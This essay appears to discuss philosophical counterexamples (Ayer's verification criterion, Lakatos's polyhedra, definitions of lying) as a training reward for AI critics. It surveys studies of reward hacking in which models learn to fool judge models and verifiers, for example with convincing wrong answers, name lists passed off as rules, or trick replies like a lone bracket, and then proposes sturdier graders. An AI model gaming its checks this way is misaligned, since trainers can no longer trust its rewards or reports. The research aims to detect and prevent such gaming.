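A grader that marked cases down for being contrived would give Church almost no credit. Nobody has wanted to assert D, and Church's argument depends on the exact wording of Ayer's conditions, much like literal refutations of carelessly worded conjectures. But Ayer can't dismiss the result as an edge case, because he wrote the criterion to exclude sentences like "The Absolute is lazy", and it lets in either that sentence or its denial. Church also didn't need anyone's intuition about an unusual example, because Ayer had already judged such sentences meaningless.

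That suggests a counterexample is probably important if it conflicts with a verdict that the defender has already said she cares about. The flaw also recurred as philosophers kept proposing new versions of the criterion and refuting them. In 1989 Crispin Wright returned to a version of his own in a paper subtitled *Another Puncture, Another Patch*. These failures don't show that observation has nothing to do with meaning. Someone attracted to Ayer's idea can keep it and say that nobody has yet managed to state it, but until someone does, she can't use it as a criterion for dismissing anybody's metaphysics.

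### The cube with a hole inside

In *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), the philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos studied how people respond to counterexamples. Most of the book is an imaginary conversation between a teacher and his pupils about Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The formula is V − E + F = 2, where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

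One pupil proposes a cube with a smaller cubic hollow inside it. The solid has two sets of corners, edges and faces, so the sum is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Other awkward solids follow:

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cubic hollow | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Cube with a smaller cube standing on its top face | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |
| Square picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |

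A pupil called Delta replies that the hollow cube isn't a polyhedron. A polyhedron, he says, is a surface made of polygons, so this is two polyhedra, one inside the other. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. The defender keeps the sentence "V − E + F = 2 for all polyhedra" but changes the meaning of "polyhedron" to exclude the monster. Delta produces a new definition for each new monster. Keiser's reply to the bald-faced lie is somewhat similar, since she keeps the traditional definition and says that the witness's statement isn't a lie. Unlike Delta, she has an independent theory of assertion to support her reply.

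Exception-barring is more honest. The defender admits that the hollow cube is a polyhedron and retreats to a claim she thinks is safe, such as "V − E + F = 2 for all *convex* polyhedra", meaning those without dents, holes or hollows. Adding "convex" is a one-word repair, like adding "deliberately". It correctly excludes the hollow cube, but it excludes far too much else, because the formula is also true of an L-shaped block, which isn't convex. It also doesn't explain why the formula fails for the hollow cube.

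Lakatos's preferred method, lemma-incorporation, starts from the proof. The version his class discusses is due to the mathematician Cauchy:

1. Remove one face and stretch the rest of the surface flat. This loses one face, so it is enough to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the sum doesn't change.
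3. Take away the triangles one by one from the outside. Each time, the network loses either an edge and a face, or two edges, a corner and a face. Again the sum doesn't change. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The hollow cube breaks the first step. If we remove a face from the outer surface, the inner surface is still closed and separate, so we can't stretch the two into one flat sheet. The defender therefore restricts the theorem to polyhedra that we can stretch flat after removing a face. The cube with a smaller cube on top meets this requirement but still gives 3. It breaks the second step, because the face around the base of the small cube is ring-shaped, and a line drawn across a ring adds an edge without dividing the face in two. The defender then adds a condition on faces.

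The theorem now covers the L-shaped block, and the defender has learned something about why it is true. Mathematicians eventually found a more general theorem that covers the hollow cube, which had looked like a nuisance, as an ordinary case. If no face is ring-shaped, each separate surface adds 2 to the sum and each tunnel subtracts 2, so the hollow cube gives 2 + 2 = 4 and the picture frame gives 2 − 2 = 0.

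This makes importance hard to score. Delta, the exception-barrer and the lemma-incorporator all meet the same counterexample, but Delta's response makes it trivial, while the lemma-incorporator's makes it fruitful. Its importance depends on the quality of the repair as well as on the case. Definitions in philosophy seldom come with proofs, so a philosopher may have no faulty proof step to find, but there is often some reasoning behind a definition. For example, someone may think that lying requires an intention to deceive because anyone who asserts something wants the hearer to believe it. The student in the dean's office is a counterexample to that reasoning, and the lesson could be that the definition should mention assertion but not what people usually aim to do by asserting.

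### "Nobody cares about that"

Telling the grader to discount strange cases is a poor way to stop a model from collecting rewards for sleepers. Smith's coins, Church's sentence and the hollow cube are useful counterexamples, and all three are stranger than a man talking in his sleep, which happens every night. Strange cases help a critic separate things that normally go together, such as justification and freedom from luck.

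The grader would do better to ask whether the flaw also appears in ordinary cases. The flaw Gettier found does, since anyone can rely on a slow clock, as Joe did, and be right by luck. The grader could let the critic tell a strange story, then ask for an everyday one with the same flaw. That wouldn't always be fair, since a deep flaw may appear only in unusual conditions.

The other danger is that the defender can dismiss any counterexample as not the sort of thing she meant to talk about. This reply can be reasonable. In *Lying and Deception*, Don Fallis considers the suggestion that, even if bald-faced lies are lies, the standard definition still captures the lies philosophers are mainly interested in, those told to deceive. In Lakatos's terms, this is exception-barring, because the defender limits her definition to deceptive lies in the hope that it is safe from counterexamples there.

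Fallis argues that she isn't, because the definition is inadequate for deceptive lies too. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a possible example. Maximilian, a crime boss, secretly believes that his henchman Alessandro is a police informant. He tells Alessandro, "There are no informants in my organization." He wants Alessandro to think that his boss believes this, but he doesn't expect Alessandro, who would know better, to believe it. Maximilian is trying to deceive Alessandro, but by the traditional definition he isn't lying, because he doesn't intend Alessandro to believe the statement. Some philosophers have changed the definition to include deception about the speaker's own beliefs.

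The reply "nobody cares about that" can be tested if the defender has to say what she does care about and write down the narrower claim, which the critic can then attack. A defender who is allowed to dismiss cases without restating her claim is no better than one whose hedge excuses every lie that counts against the principle.

A trainer could go further and ask the defender, before any critic submits a case, what she wants the definition for. Ayer would have said that he wanted to exclude metaphysics, and Church's objection would have scored very highly. A defender of the traditional definition of lying might have said that she wanted to explain why lying is wrong. But this method accounts only for purposes the defender already knows about. Before the exceptions to Euler's formula were found, nobody who held it would have listed counting a solid's surfaces among its purposes. A grader that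 relied on stated purposes would have given the hollow cube a low mark, even though it led to the wider law.

Drucker and Mahowald asked raters to score each counterexample from 1 ("trivial edge case") to 5 ("reveals fundamental flaw"), and the raters only partly agreed. This is unsurprising if a counterexample's importance depends on the defender's purposes and on repairs that nobody has made yet. A grader could also let a defender repair the definition and then check what changed, but poor repairs, like Delta's, would hide the value of a good counterexample.

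### When the theory outweighs the verdict

So far the defender has accepted the verdict on each case and argued about whether it matters. She may also reject the verdict because her theory is so good, and Weatherson thinks she is sometimes right to do so.

Weatherson starts from a difference between ethics and the theory of knowledge. Most people feel that punishing an innocent person would be wrong even if it produced the best results overall. That intuition counts against utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best results, but few philosophers think it refutes the theory by itself. In the theory of knowledge, philosophers usually treat a contrary intuition about one case as enough to refute a theory. Weatherson sees no good reason for the difference, and he thinks the theorists of knowledge are usually the ones making the mistake.

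Intuitions are fallible. Many people once found slavery acceptable. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that an act like scratching one's head is neither voluntary nor involuntary. Paul Grice explained the mistake. The scratching is voluntary, but it would be odd to *call* it that because there is normally no reason to mention it. Weatherson prefers Grice's account because it is simpler and explains why the intuition arises, although Ryle's fits more of what people are inclined to say.

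Weatherson proposes four criteria for judging a theory:

- It should conflict with few intuitions, and with weak ones more than strong ones.
- It shouldn't have unacceptable theoretical consequences.
- It should pick out something theoretically significant and explain it in significant terms.
- It should be simple.

A counterexample bears only on the first of the four criteria. The theory that knowledge is justified true belief does badly on it, but Weatherson thinks the theory may do better than its rivals on the other three, and that this might be enough to make it correct. He calls this possible, "although perhaps not likely". He also mentions the idea that some obscure or fantastic cases are "spoils to the victor", meaning that whichever theory wins on other grounds settles them.

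The disagreement is over V(c). Readers supply an opinion about V(c), and Weatherson argues that a good enough theory can be evidence that the opinion is wrong. Mizrahi reaches a related conclusion by logic. A counterexample shows only that either the theory or some auxiliary assumption is false, and one such assumption is that intuitive judgements about imaginary cases are a good guide to the truth.

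One objection is that someone who calls Smith's belief knowledge has changed the meaning of "know". Weatherson replies that people can be wrong about how their own words apply. The ancients who said that whales are fish used "fish" in the same sense we do and said something false. On his view, which he takes from David Lewis, a word means the property that best combines fitting most of our use of the word with being natural, in the sense of marking a real division between things. If no other natural property is close to our use of "know", the word could mean justified true belief even though we hesitate to say that Smith knows.

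Defenders can't dismiss every counterexample this way. Weatherson says that a theory "can be reformist" but "cannot be revolutionary", so it can overrule only a limited number of intuitions. It also helps a great deal if the defender can explain why people make the mistake. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska likewise say that anyone who keeps the traditional definition of lying but denies that bald-faced liars intend to deceive must explain why people wrongly take them for liars.

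The running definition would probably fail by Weatherson's standards. It is simple, but it counts every actor, novelist and joker as a liar, which conflicts with a great many strong intuitions. Sorensen's definition, which replaces "say" with "assert", is just as short and gets these cases right, at least if he can explain what asserting is, which Carson complains he hasn't done.

Peter Klein suggested to Weatherson a better way to use Gettier's cases. A belief can be both justified and true because its justification is connected to its truth, or merely by accident, as with Smith's coins. So "justified true belief" may describe two unrelated things rather than name a natural property. If so, the theory loses the advantage that was supposed to outweigh the intuition against it. Weatherson finds this persuasive, at least at first sight, and calls it a good illustration of how philosophers should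 use counterexamples. He adds that few of the examples in Shope's book would support such an argument.

Klein's argument gives a critic an answer to a defender who doesn't care about the ten coins. The critic uses the story to show that the definition groups together things that don't belong together, so he no longer relies on a verdict about one odd case. The sleeper could be used the same way. People who say what they don't believe include liars, actors, engineers testing microphones and sleep talkers, and they seem to have little else in common. A critic would need to submit that argument along with the sleeper to have a real objection to the definition rather than an edge case.

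## How often a judge model accepts a bad counterexample

A bad counterexample earns a reward only if the grader accepts it. Drucker and Mahowald provide the most direct evidence of how often that happens. They compared a judge model's marks with those of five people.

### The Counterexample Game

Drucker and Mahowald had language models attack and repair definitions of ten nouns and ten verbs. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple opening definition for each word. One instance of a model then gave a realistic scenario as a counterexample, another instance repaired the definition, and the cycle repeated.

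They ran the game in two set-ups, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge in both:

| | One model | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, picked at random for each step |
| Rounds per chain | 10 | 50 |
| Counterexamples written | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| Counterexamples judged | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Share the judge accepted | 36% | 21% |

The judge put each counterexample into one of four categories:

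- Valid, because the definition is too broad.
- Valid, because the definition is too narrow.
- Invalid, because the definition already classifies the case correctly.
- Invalid, because the case is confusing or unrealistic, or has nothing to do with the definition.

Suppose a dinner guest calls burnt fish delicious to spare his host's feelings. A model offers this as a counterexample to the definition of lying, claiming that the guest is only being polite and isn't lying. The counterexample is invalid because the definition counts him as lying and most people would agree, since a white lie is still a lie.

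### Five people and the same sixty cases

Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students marked 60 counterexamples, using the same four categories. The cases came from rounds 1, 3 and 5 of chains that Opus had played alone, and the raters didn't know which round a case came from. On average they accepted 32% of the cases, while the judge accepted 60%.

Five people and 60 cases make 300 pairs of a person and a case. Drucker and Mahowald report that the person and the judge disagreed in 108 of them, and that in 96 of the 108 the judge had accepted a case that the person rejected. The rest of this table follows from the two acceptance rates:

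| | Person accepted | Person rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 84 | 96 | 180 |
| Judge rejected | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| Total | 96 | 204 | 300 |

Some cases were easy. In one, the definition was that a game is an activity done for fun, and the counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself. All five people and the judge accepted it, since poker is still a game.

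Another counterexample to a definition of "game" used children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people rejected it because they didn't think make-believe without rules is a game, and the fifth thought it plausible that it is. The judge accepted it, and its stated reason was that developmental psychologists and game theorists count make-believe as a game and that people ordinarily call it one.

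The judge's reason has some merit, but a model trained on a great deal of text can find some authority for almost any verdict. It could defend the polite guest by citing writers on etiquette who distinguish tact from lying. Drucker and Mahowald noticed that the judge nearly always quoted clauses of the definition and suggested refinements, whereas people tended to give a quick verdict such as "classic!" or admit that they weren't sure. Looking for flaws in the definition may make the judge too ready to find one, though nobody has tested this.

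### Agreement hides the direction of the errors

Two people who mark cases at random will sometimes agree by luck, so Drucker and Mahowald also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the amount of agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. They also correlated the raters' scores for importance:

| Who is compared | Same verdict | Kappa | Correlation on importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 57–78% | 0.10–0.38 | 0.23–0.52 |
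| One person and the judge | 57–72% | 0.23–0.46 | 0.37–0.53 |
| Majority of the people and the judge | 68% | 0.42 | 0.59 |

By these measures, the judge agrees with a person about as well as another person does. A trainer might conclude from agreement alone that the judge could replace a human marker.

But 89% of the disagreements were in the critic's favour. This matters more for a reward than for a benchmark, because training makes the critic more likely to write counterexamples like the bad ones the grader accepts. When the grader wrongly rejects a good counterexample, the critic loses only one reward.

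### What such a judge would pay for

Drucker and Mahowald didn't propose using their judge as a reward, but their counts allow a rough calculation of what it would reward. If a case is good when the person accepted it and bad when the person rejected it, the judge accepted 84 of 96 good cases (88%) and 96 of 204 bad ones (47%). Bad cases made up 96 of its 180 acceptances (53%).

If a share g of a critic's submissions is good and the two rates stay the same, the share of rewards that go to bad cases is

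0.47(1 − g) / [0.47(1 − g) + 0.88g].

| Good submissions | Rewards that go to bad cases |
|---|---|
| 50% | 35% |
| 32% (the sixty cases) | 53% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 1% | 98% |

Good counterexamples may well be rare. The judge accepted 48% of the three models' counterexamples in the first round and only 9% in the last, when the definitions were nearly nine times as long. Definitions become harder to refute as they improve or simply get longer.

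The same fall shows that the rates change. A judge that always accepted 47% of bad counterexamples could not have accepted only 9% of all counterexamples, so it must have been much stricter with the late ones. A trainer should therefore expect the 83% if only a tenth of the submissions are good and the bad ones are as convincing as those the five people marked. The late counterexamples seem to have been less convincing, but the models that wrote them were not rewarded for persuading the judge.

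The judge's acceptance rate also depended on the concept, ranging from 12% for "mistake" to 55% for "neighbour" in the chains that Opus played alone. A critic that could choose its own targets would learn to attack definitions of "neighbour", whether those definitions are worse or the judge is just more lenient about them.

The judge is not to blame for all of the 53%, because people also disagree with each other. Any two of the five people disagreed about 32% of the cases on average. Across all pairs, a given person accepted and a given colleague rejected about half that share, or 16% of the cases. Since people accepted 32% of cases overall, a colleague would reject about half of what any one of them accepted. A single person giving out rewards would therefore do hardly better than the judge by this measure. The judge differs more clearly in leniency, as it accepted 47% of the cases that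 a person rejected, while people accepted about 24% of the cases that a colleague rejected.

The study has other limits, the most important being that it didn't train any models. It had only five raters, two of whom designed the experiment. The judge marked cases written by another instance of the same model, and it may favour arguments in its own style. Drucker and Mahowald treat the judge's acceptance rates as upper bounds on what people would accept. All the models are now out of date, and a newer judge might be stricter.

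### More convincing wrong answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model against a judge on school maths problems whose answers a program can check. The model, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, wrote four answers to each problem and judged them itself. Training then made it favour answers like those it had accepted over answers like those it had rejected. Zhou checked the results against an answer key that the model never saw, either when answering or when judging. The answer format suppressed the model's reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers that the judge could accept.

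After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 72%, while the share of correct answers went from 21% to 20%. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the share of correct answers hardly changed, so the inflation came from training against the judge.

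The new wrong answers also fooled models that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 57% | 77% |

Requiring a panel of judges to agree did not solve this problem in Zhou's experiment. Zhou trained the model against three judges from different developers, and the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Zhou attributes this to the judges all responding to how plausible an answer looks, so that making an answer more plausible persuades all of them. A panel of judge models might have outvoted Opus on make-believe, but it would be less help against a critic that had learned to make bad verdicts sound reasonable.

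Let a be the share of submissions that are right, f the share of wrong ones that the judge accepts, and t the share of right ones that it accepts. The judge's acceptance rate exceeds the true share by

(1 − a)f − a(1 − t),

which can't be more than 1 − a. A model that is usually right therefore leaves little room for inflation. When Zhou let the model reason at length, it solved 84% of the problems, and the gap after training was only 9 percentage points.

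Counterexamples are nearer the other extreme. For Drucker and Mahowald's sixty cases, a is 0.32, f is 0.47 and t is 0.88. This gives a gap of 0.28, the difference between the judge's 60% acceptance rate and the people's 32%. The limit is 0.68, so training could more than double the gap.

Zhou found that a judge told to solve the problem itself and reject doubtful answers still accepted 72% of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 problems. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, it accepted only 1.2%. The method needs a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, it helped larger judges but made the smallest one slightly worse.

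The equivalent for counterexamples is to have the judge write its own verdict on the case before it sees the critic's. This would probably help less than it does in maths, where a judge that gets a sum wrong seldom arrives at the same wrong number as the model it is marking. There are only two possible verdicts on the polite guest, so if the judge and the critic are both wrong about him, they will always agree.

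### Tasks without an answer key

Philosophy is more like medical advice than school maths, because good answers have several virtues and a program can't check them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own list of criteria, and a judge model decided which of them an answer met. Three stronger models checked the judge's decisions but didn't affect the reward.

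Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met, and measured the share that three stronger models all marked as unmet. With a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

Mahmoud and colleagues had measured both judges before training, against the majority vote of the three stronger models. The first row below gives the same figures for Drucker and Mahowald's judge, measured against one person at a time:

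| Judge and task | Agreed with the reference | Accepted wrongly | Rejected wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, counterexamples | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| GPT-4o mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |

The comparison is rough, because a majority is a steadier reference than a single person. But Opus made more errors in the critic's favour than GPT-4o mini did, even though it is a much more capable model. So a reward for counterexamples would probably start out at least as exploitable as the weak judge's reward was.

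In about a third of the wrongly credited criteria, the answer met only part of the criterion. In about another third, it left the required point unstated, and in the rest it only touched on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

Giving credit for part of a criterion is especially risky with counterexamples, because the critic has to be right about both the verdict and the definition. The critic is right only about the definition in the case of the polite guest, and only about the verdict in the case of the man who misread the timetable.

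Even with the strong judge, training made the model's answers less accurate, less concise and less relevant, though they covered more points. Judges that used the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, while judges that assessed the answers as a whole preferred the original model's. A critic could similarly learn to meet every formal requirement on a counterexample while producing less interesting cases.

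In a similar experiment, Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) scored a model's medical answers during training with both the training judge and a stronger one. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31% after about 240 steps and then fell, while the training judge's kept rising to 72%. So the model did improve for a while, but a trainer who watched only the reward wouldn't have known when to stop.

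### A checker that makes no mistakes

Judge models can be fooled, but *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour when the checker was a program that can't be persuaded by argument. Each task describes some trains, labels them eastbound or westbound, and asks for a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The program checks whether the rule gives every train the right label, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without explaining the labels.

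To detect this, Helff and colleagues also tested each answer on a copy of the task with the trains renamed, where a real rule still works but a list of names doesn't. On the 250 hardest tasks, GPT-5 nano gave such a list 184 times, GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning effort 59 times, and GPT-5 once. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models never did. As far as outsiders know, of these models, developers trained only the GPT-5 ones on rewards from automatic checkers. Some answers presented the list as a rule, for example by defining an eastbound train as one that has this car or that car, with every car named individually.

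That comparison can't prove that the rewards were the cause, since the models differ in many ways. So Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, on these tasks for about 500 steps. The first copy earned its reward on the original trains and the second on the renamed ones. In the first copy, the reward and the score on renamed trains rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept climbing while the score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. No gap appeared in the second copy.

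This is the same kind of failure as when Dafny programs satisfied a specification without solving the problem, but here a controlled comparison shows that the checker caused it. Similarly, a judge that made no mistakes about verdicts would still accept any number of counterexamples in which someone talks in their sleep.

### Which weakness a critic would find

Training can't reward a trick that the model never tries. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied 14 tricks that make judge models mark a maths answer correct, such as replying with a single bracket or with only the words "Thought process:". Before training, they measured how often the model used each trick and how often the judge accepted it, and multiplied the two. The model learned to exploit a trick in 12 of their 36 main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the trick with the highest product. The trick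 with the highest acceptance rate was the first exploited in only six of those runs.

Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers used any of these tricks, so Lyu and colleagues had to plant them in the model's earlier training data. Opus, however, produced bad counterexamples without any encouragement, and the five raters rejected about two-thirds of the sixty counterexamples it wrote.

Lyu and colleagues' account also gives some reason for optimism. The training method they used compares several answers to the same question, and a type of answer becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the average answer in its group. Drucker and Mahowald's judge accepted 88% of good cases and 47% of bad ones, so training against it would favour good cases on the whole, even if good cases were so scarce that most of the rewards went to bad ones. But the judge might accept some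 particular kind of bad case more often than average, and training would then make that kind more common. Nobody knows whether this happens, because the published figures don't break down the judge's mistakes by tactic. A trainer could find out by sorting a few hundred of a critic's submissions by tactic before training and having people check what the judge accepted.

In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the model exploited tricks only on hard problems. When nearly every answer in a group fails, a trick that succeeds is strongly reinforced. This suggests that a critic would be most likely to learn such tricks on well-repaired definitions, which have few good counterexamples.

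A model may also easily discover bad counterexamples that the judge accepts, because they resemble good ones. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a bias in a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves, and trained a model against that judge. The model exploited the bias in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start sooner when the favoured feature was already correlated with good answers. Good counterexamples often contain odd situations and actors, so a model might learn early to exploit a judge biased towards either.

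### Leaks that didn't grow

Some flawed rewards do not get worse under training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models to write programs and rewarded programs that passed a set of tests. One group of models was trained with the original tests, about three per task, which some wrong programs could pass. The other was trained with about a hundred generated tests per task. In the main experiment, 2,821 programs earned a reward under the original tests but failed the larger set, and Zhang found that about 48% of them were definitely wrong.

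But the share of rewards going to such programs didn't grow over 400 training steps. The models trained on the original tests ended only 0.2 percentage points behind the others on new tasks. The untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the models new ways to game the tests. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

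When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, the judge's acceptance rate rose sharply in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

One reason for the difference may be that the style of a wrong program doesn't affect whether it passes a fixed set of tests, whereas a critic can vary its argument until a judge model accepts it. If so, a reward for counterexamples is more like Zhou's experiment than Zhang's. Even if the judge's mistakes didn't increase, a critic as accurate as Opus 4.5 would from the start get about half of its rewards for cases that a human rater would reject.

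## Graders that check each part of a counterexample and penalise bad ones

Drucker and Mahowald's judge put each counterexample into one of four categories in a single step. To do that well, it had to work out what the definition meant, what happened in the story, and whether the verdict was right. A mistake about any of these could lead to the wrong category, and nobody could tell from the category alone where the mistake was. A grader could instead answer these questions separately, and the trainer could penalise the critic for counterexamples that fail.

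Nobody seems to have tried such a grader on philosophical definitions. The arguments for it rest on how the low-effort tactics work, some arithmetic, and a little evidence from models trained to criticise code and other models' answers.

Suppose a critic submits this counterexample to the definition of lying: "A castle guide tells visitors that the ghost of a countess walks the east tower at every full moon. He doesn't believe in ghosts. He isn't lying, so the definition is too broad." It's hard to say whether this counterexample is good, so it's useful to run it through the checks.

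### Quoting the definition

A program can compare the sentence that the critic attacks with the sentence that the defender wrote, and reject the submission if they differ by even one character. This check takes almost no compute and stops a critic from dropping a qualifier or changing "you don't believe it's true" to "you believe it isn't true". McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used a similar format for CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to review code, which attached each comment to a quoted passage of the code.

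A critic can still quote the sentence exactly and then misstate it, for example by adding "In other words, anyone who says something false is lying." The simplest fix is to ban restatements. That works for a one-sentence definition, but a critic who attacks a principle set out in a long passage may need to say what he takes the principle to be. The defender should then confirm the restatement before she sees the case, because afterwards she has a motive to reject it.

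"Is this what you mean?" is a weak question, because people sometimes accept distorted versions of their own views, as Cephalus may have done. It is better to ask the defender about a case that fits only one of the two wordings. If she says that her definition covers the used-car salesman who has no idea whether his claim is true, then she doesn't mean "you believe it isn't true". This takes one extra question per restatement. If a model plays the defender, the critic may also learn which distortions that model tends to accept.

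### Trying every reading

A case refutes a loosely worded definition outright only if it succeeds on every admissible reading, so the grader can list the readings and test the case against each one. On the reading where "say" means "put into words", the definition counts the guide as lying, so the critic is right if the guide isn't lying. On the reading where "say" means "assert", the result depends on whether the guide asserts the ghost stories he tells tourists. If he doesn't, the definition correctly doesn't count him as lying, and the case fails on that reading.

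This check stops the critic from choosing whichever reading suits him, but only if the list of readings comes from people or models with no stake in the result. A critic who wrote the list would leave out the reading on which the case fails, and a defender could add readings that nobody would use.

A definition with three loose words, which have three, two and two meanings, has twelve readings. If the grader applies each reading correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, a case that succeeds on all twelve will pass only 0.95¹² = 54% of the time. The trainer can reduce these wrong rejections by varying only the words that matter to the case. For example, the guide is certain that there are no ghosts, so the trainer doesn't need to try different thresholds for "believe".

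### Two judges who each see half

The grader can also work out T(c) and V(c) separately, so that no judge ever assesses the critic's argument:

1. The critic records whether the definition is supposed to be too broad or too narrow. The judges don't see this.
2. One judge reads the story without the definition or the critic's verdict, and says whether the guide is lying.
3. Another judge reads the story and the definition, with an invented word in place of "lie": "To blick is to say something when you don't believe it's true. Did the guide blick?"
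4. A program checks whether the two answers differ in the direction that the critic recorded.

This stops a critic from persuading a judge to reach a false verdict, and from simply stating the verdict, as in the story of Martin, who believed he had locked the door. The invented word makes it harder for the second judge to read its own idea of lying into the definition.

Some evidence suggests that judges need an independent opinion to compare with. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that compare two answers to a question and criticise them. They marked 49 of these criticisms by hand as sound or unsound, then tested how often judge models agreed. In one method, the judge said whether the criticism was correct. In another, it measured how well the criticism matched the main points a human critic had made about the same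 answers.

| Judge | Asked directly | Compared with a human's main points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

GPT-4o mini did much worse than a coin toss when asked directly. That could happen if most of the criticisms were bad and it accepted nearly all of them. The sample is small, and the gains are probably larger than a blind verdict would give, because the human's points are closer to an answer key.

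How much the method helps with counterexamples depends on the judges' error rates. Suppose the judge of the story is wrong 20% of the time, the judge who applies the definition is wrong 5% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

- A critic submits an ordinary liar and claims that he isn't lying. The case passes if the judge of the story is wrong and the other is right: 0.20 × 0.95 = 19%.
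- A critic submits the man who misread the timetable, who isn't lying, and claims that the definition counts him as lying. The case passes only if the judge who applies the definition is wrong and the other is right: 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%.
- A good case passes if both judges are right: 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%.

This would be a large improvement on Drucker and Mahowald's judge, which accepted 47% of bad cases. But the grader would now reject 24% of good cases, about twice as many as that judge did.

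The critic would also learn to look for stories that the first judge gets wrong, such as children's make-believe, so the 19% figure would not stay the same. Loaded words in the story would still sway that judge. The judge might even guess which answer would help the critic, because a question about lying attached to a strange story suggests the answer "no". The trainer can make guessing harder by mixing in ordinary lies and honest remarks. With one such decoy per submission, the check takes four judgements instead of one.

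### Questions for a thin story

Readers of the guide's story may imagine different scenes and so disagree about whether he is lying. On a Halloween tour where everyone is laughing, he is much like the actor playing the queen. If a nervous guest has asked whether the tower is safe to sleep in, the guide may well be lying.

The grader can find such gaps by asking neutral questions. Someone who knows the definition and its main rivals writes them, since they have to cover whatever the verdict might depend on. Readers who haven't seen the definition answer "yes", "no" or "the story doesn't settle it":

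- Do the visitors think that the guide believes in the ghost?
- Does he want them to believe in it?
- Will anyone act on what he says?

If the readers can't settle a question that affects the verdict, the grader returns the story so the critic can add the missing fact. This stops the critic from submitting a vague story and relying on the grader to imagine a version that works. It also separates underdescribed cases from wrong ones, so the trainer can penalise only the wrong ones.

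Letting the critic revise without penalty also lets it probe the grader, though. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, wrote deliberately faulty checkers for arithmetic answers and for the structured requests that models send to other programs. A simple search through a fixed pool of answers found a wrong one that earned the reward within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials for arithmetic and 98 of 100 for the requests, and within four attempts in every trial. Those checkers were much cruder than a judge model and the pool contained many wrong answers, but the result suggests that extra attempts greatly help a critic that is trying to cheat. One revision is probably enough, and the critic only needs to be told which question was unsettled.

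Critics may also respond by adding too many stipulations to the story, so the grader still needs a length limit. Longer definitions take more grading, since putting ten questions to three readers means thirty answers per case.

### Three judges and the same mistake

The trainer can have several judge models mark each case, since one may catch what another misses. The benefit depends on how the panel votes and whether its members make the same mistakes. The table starts from the rates for Drucker and Mahowald's judge.

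| Rule | Bad cases accepted | Good cases accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 47% | 88% |
| Majority of three, independent mistakes | 46% | 96% |
| All three must accept, independent mistakes | 10% | 67% |
| All three must accept, identical mistakes | 47% | 88% |

A majority vote accepts almost as many bad cases as a single judge, because each judge is wrong about them nearly half the time. Requiring unanimity works well if the judges' mistakes are independent, though it also rejects a third of the good cases. But the judges may well make the same mistakes, as the three in Zhou's experiment did.

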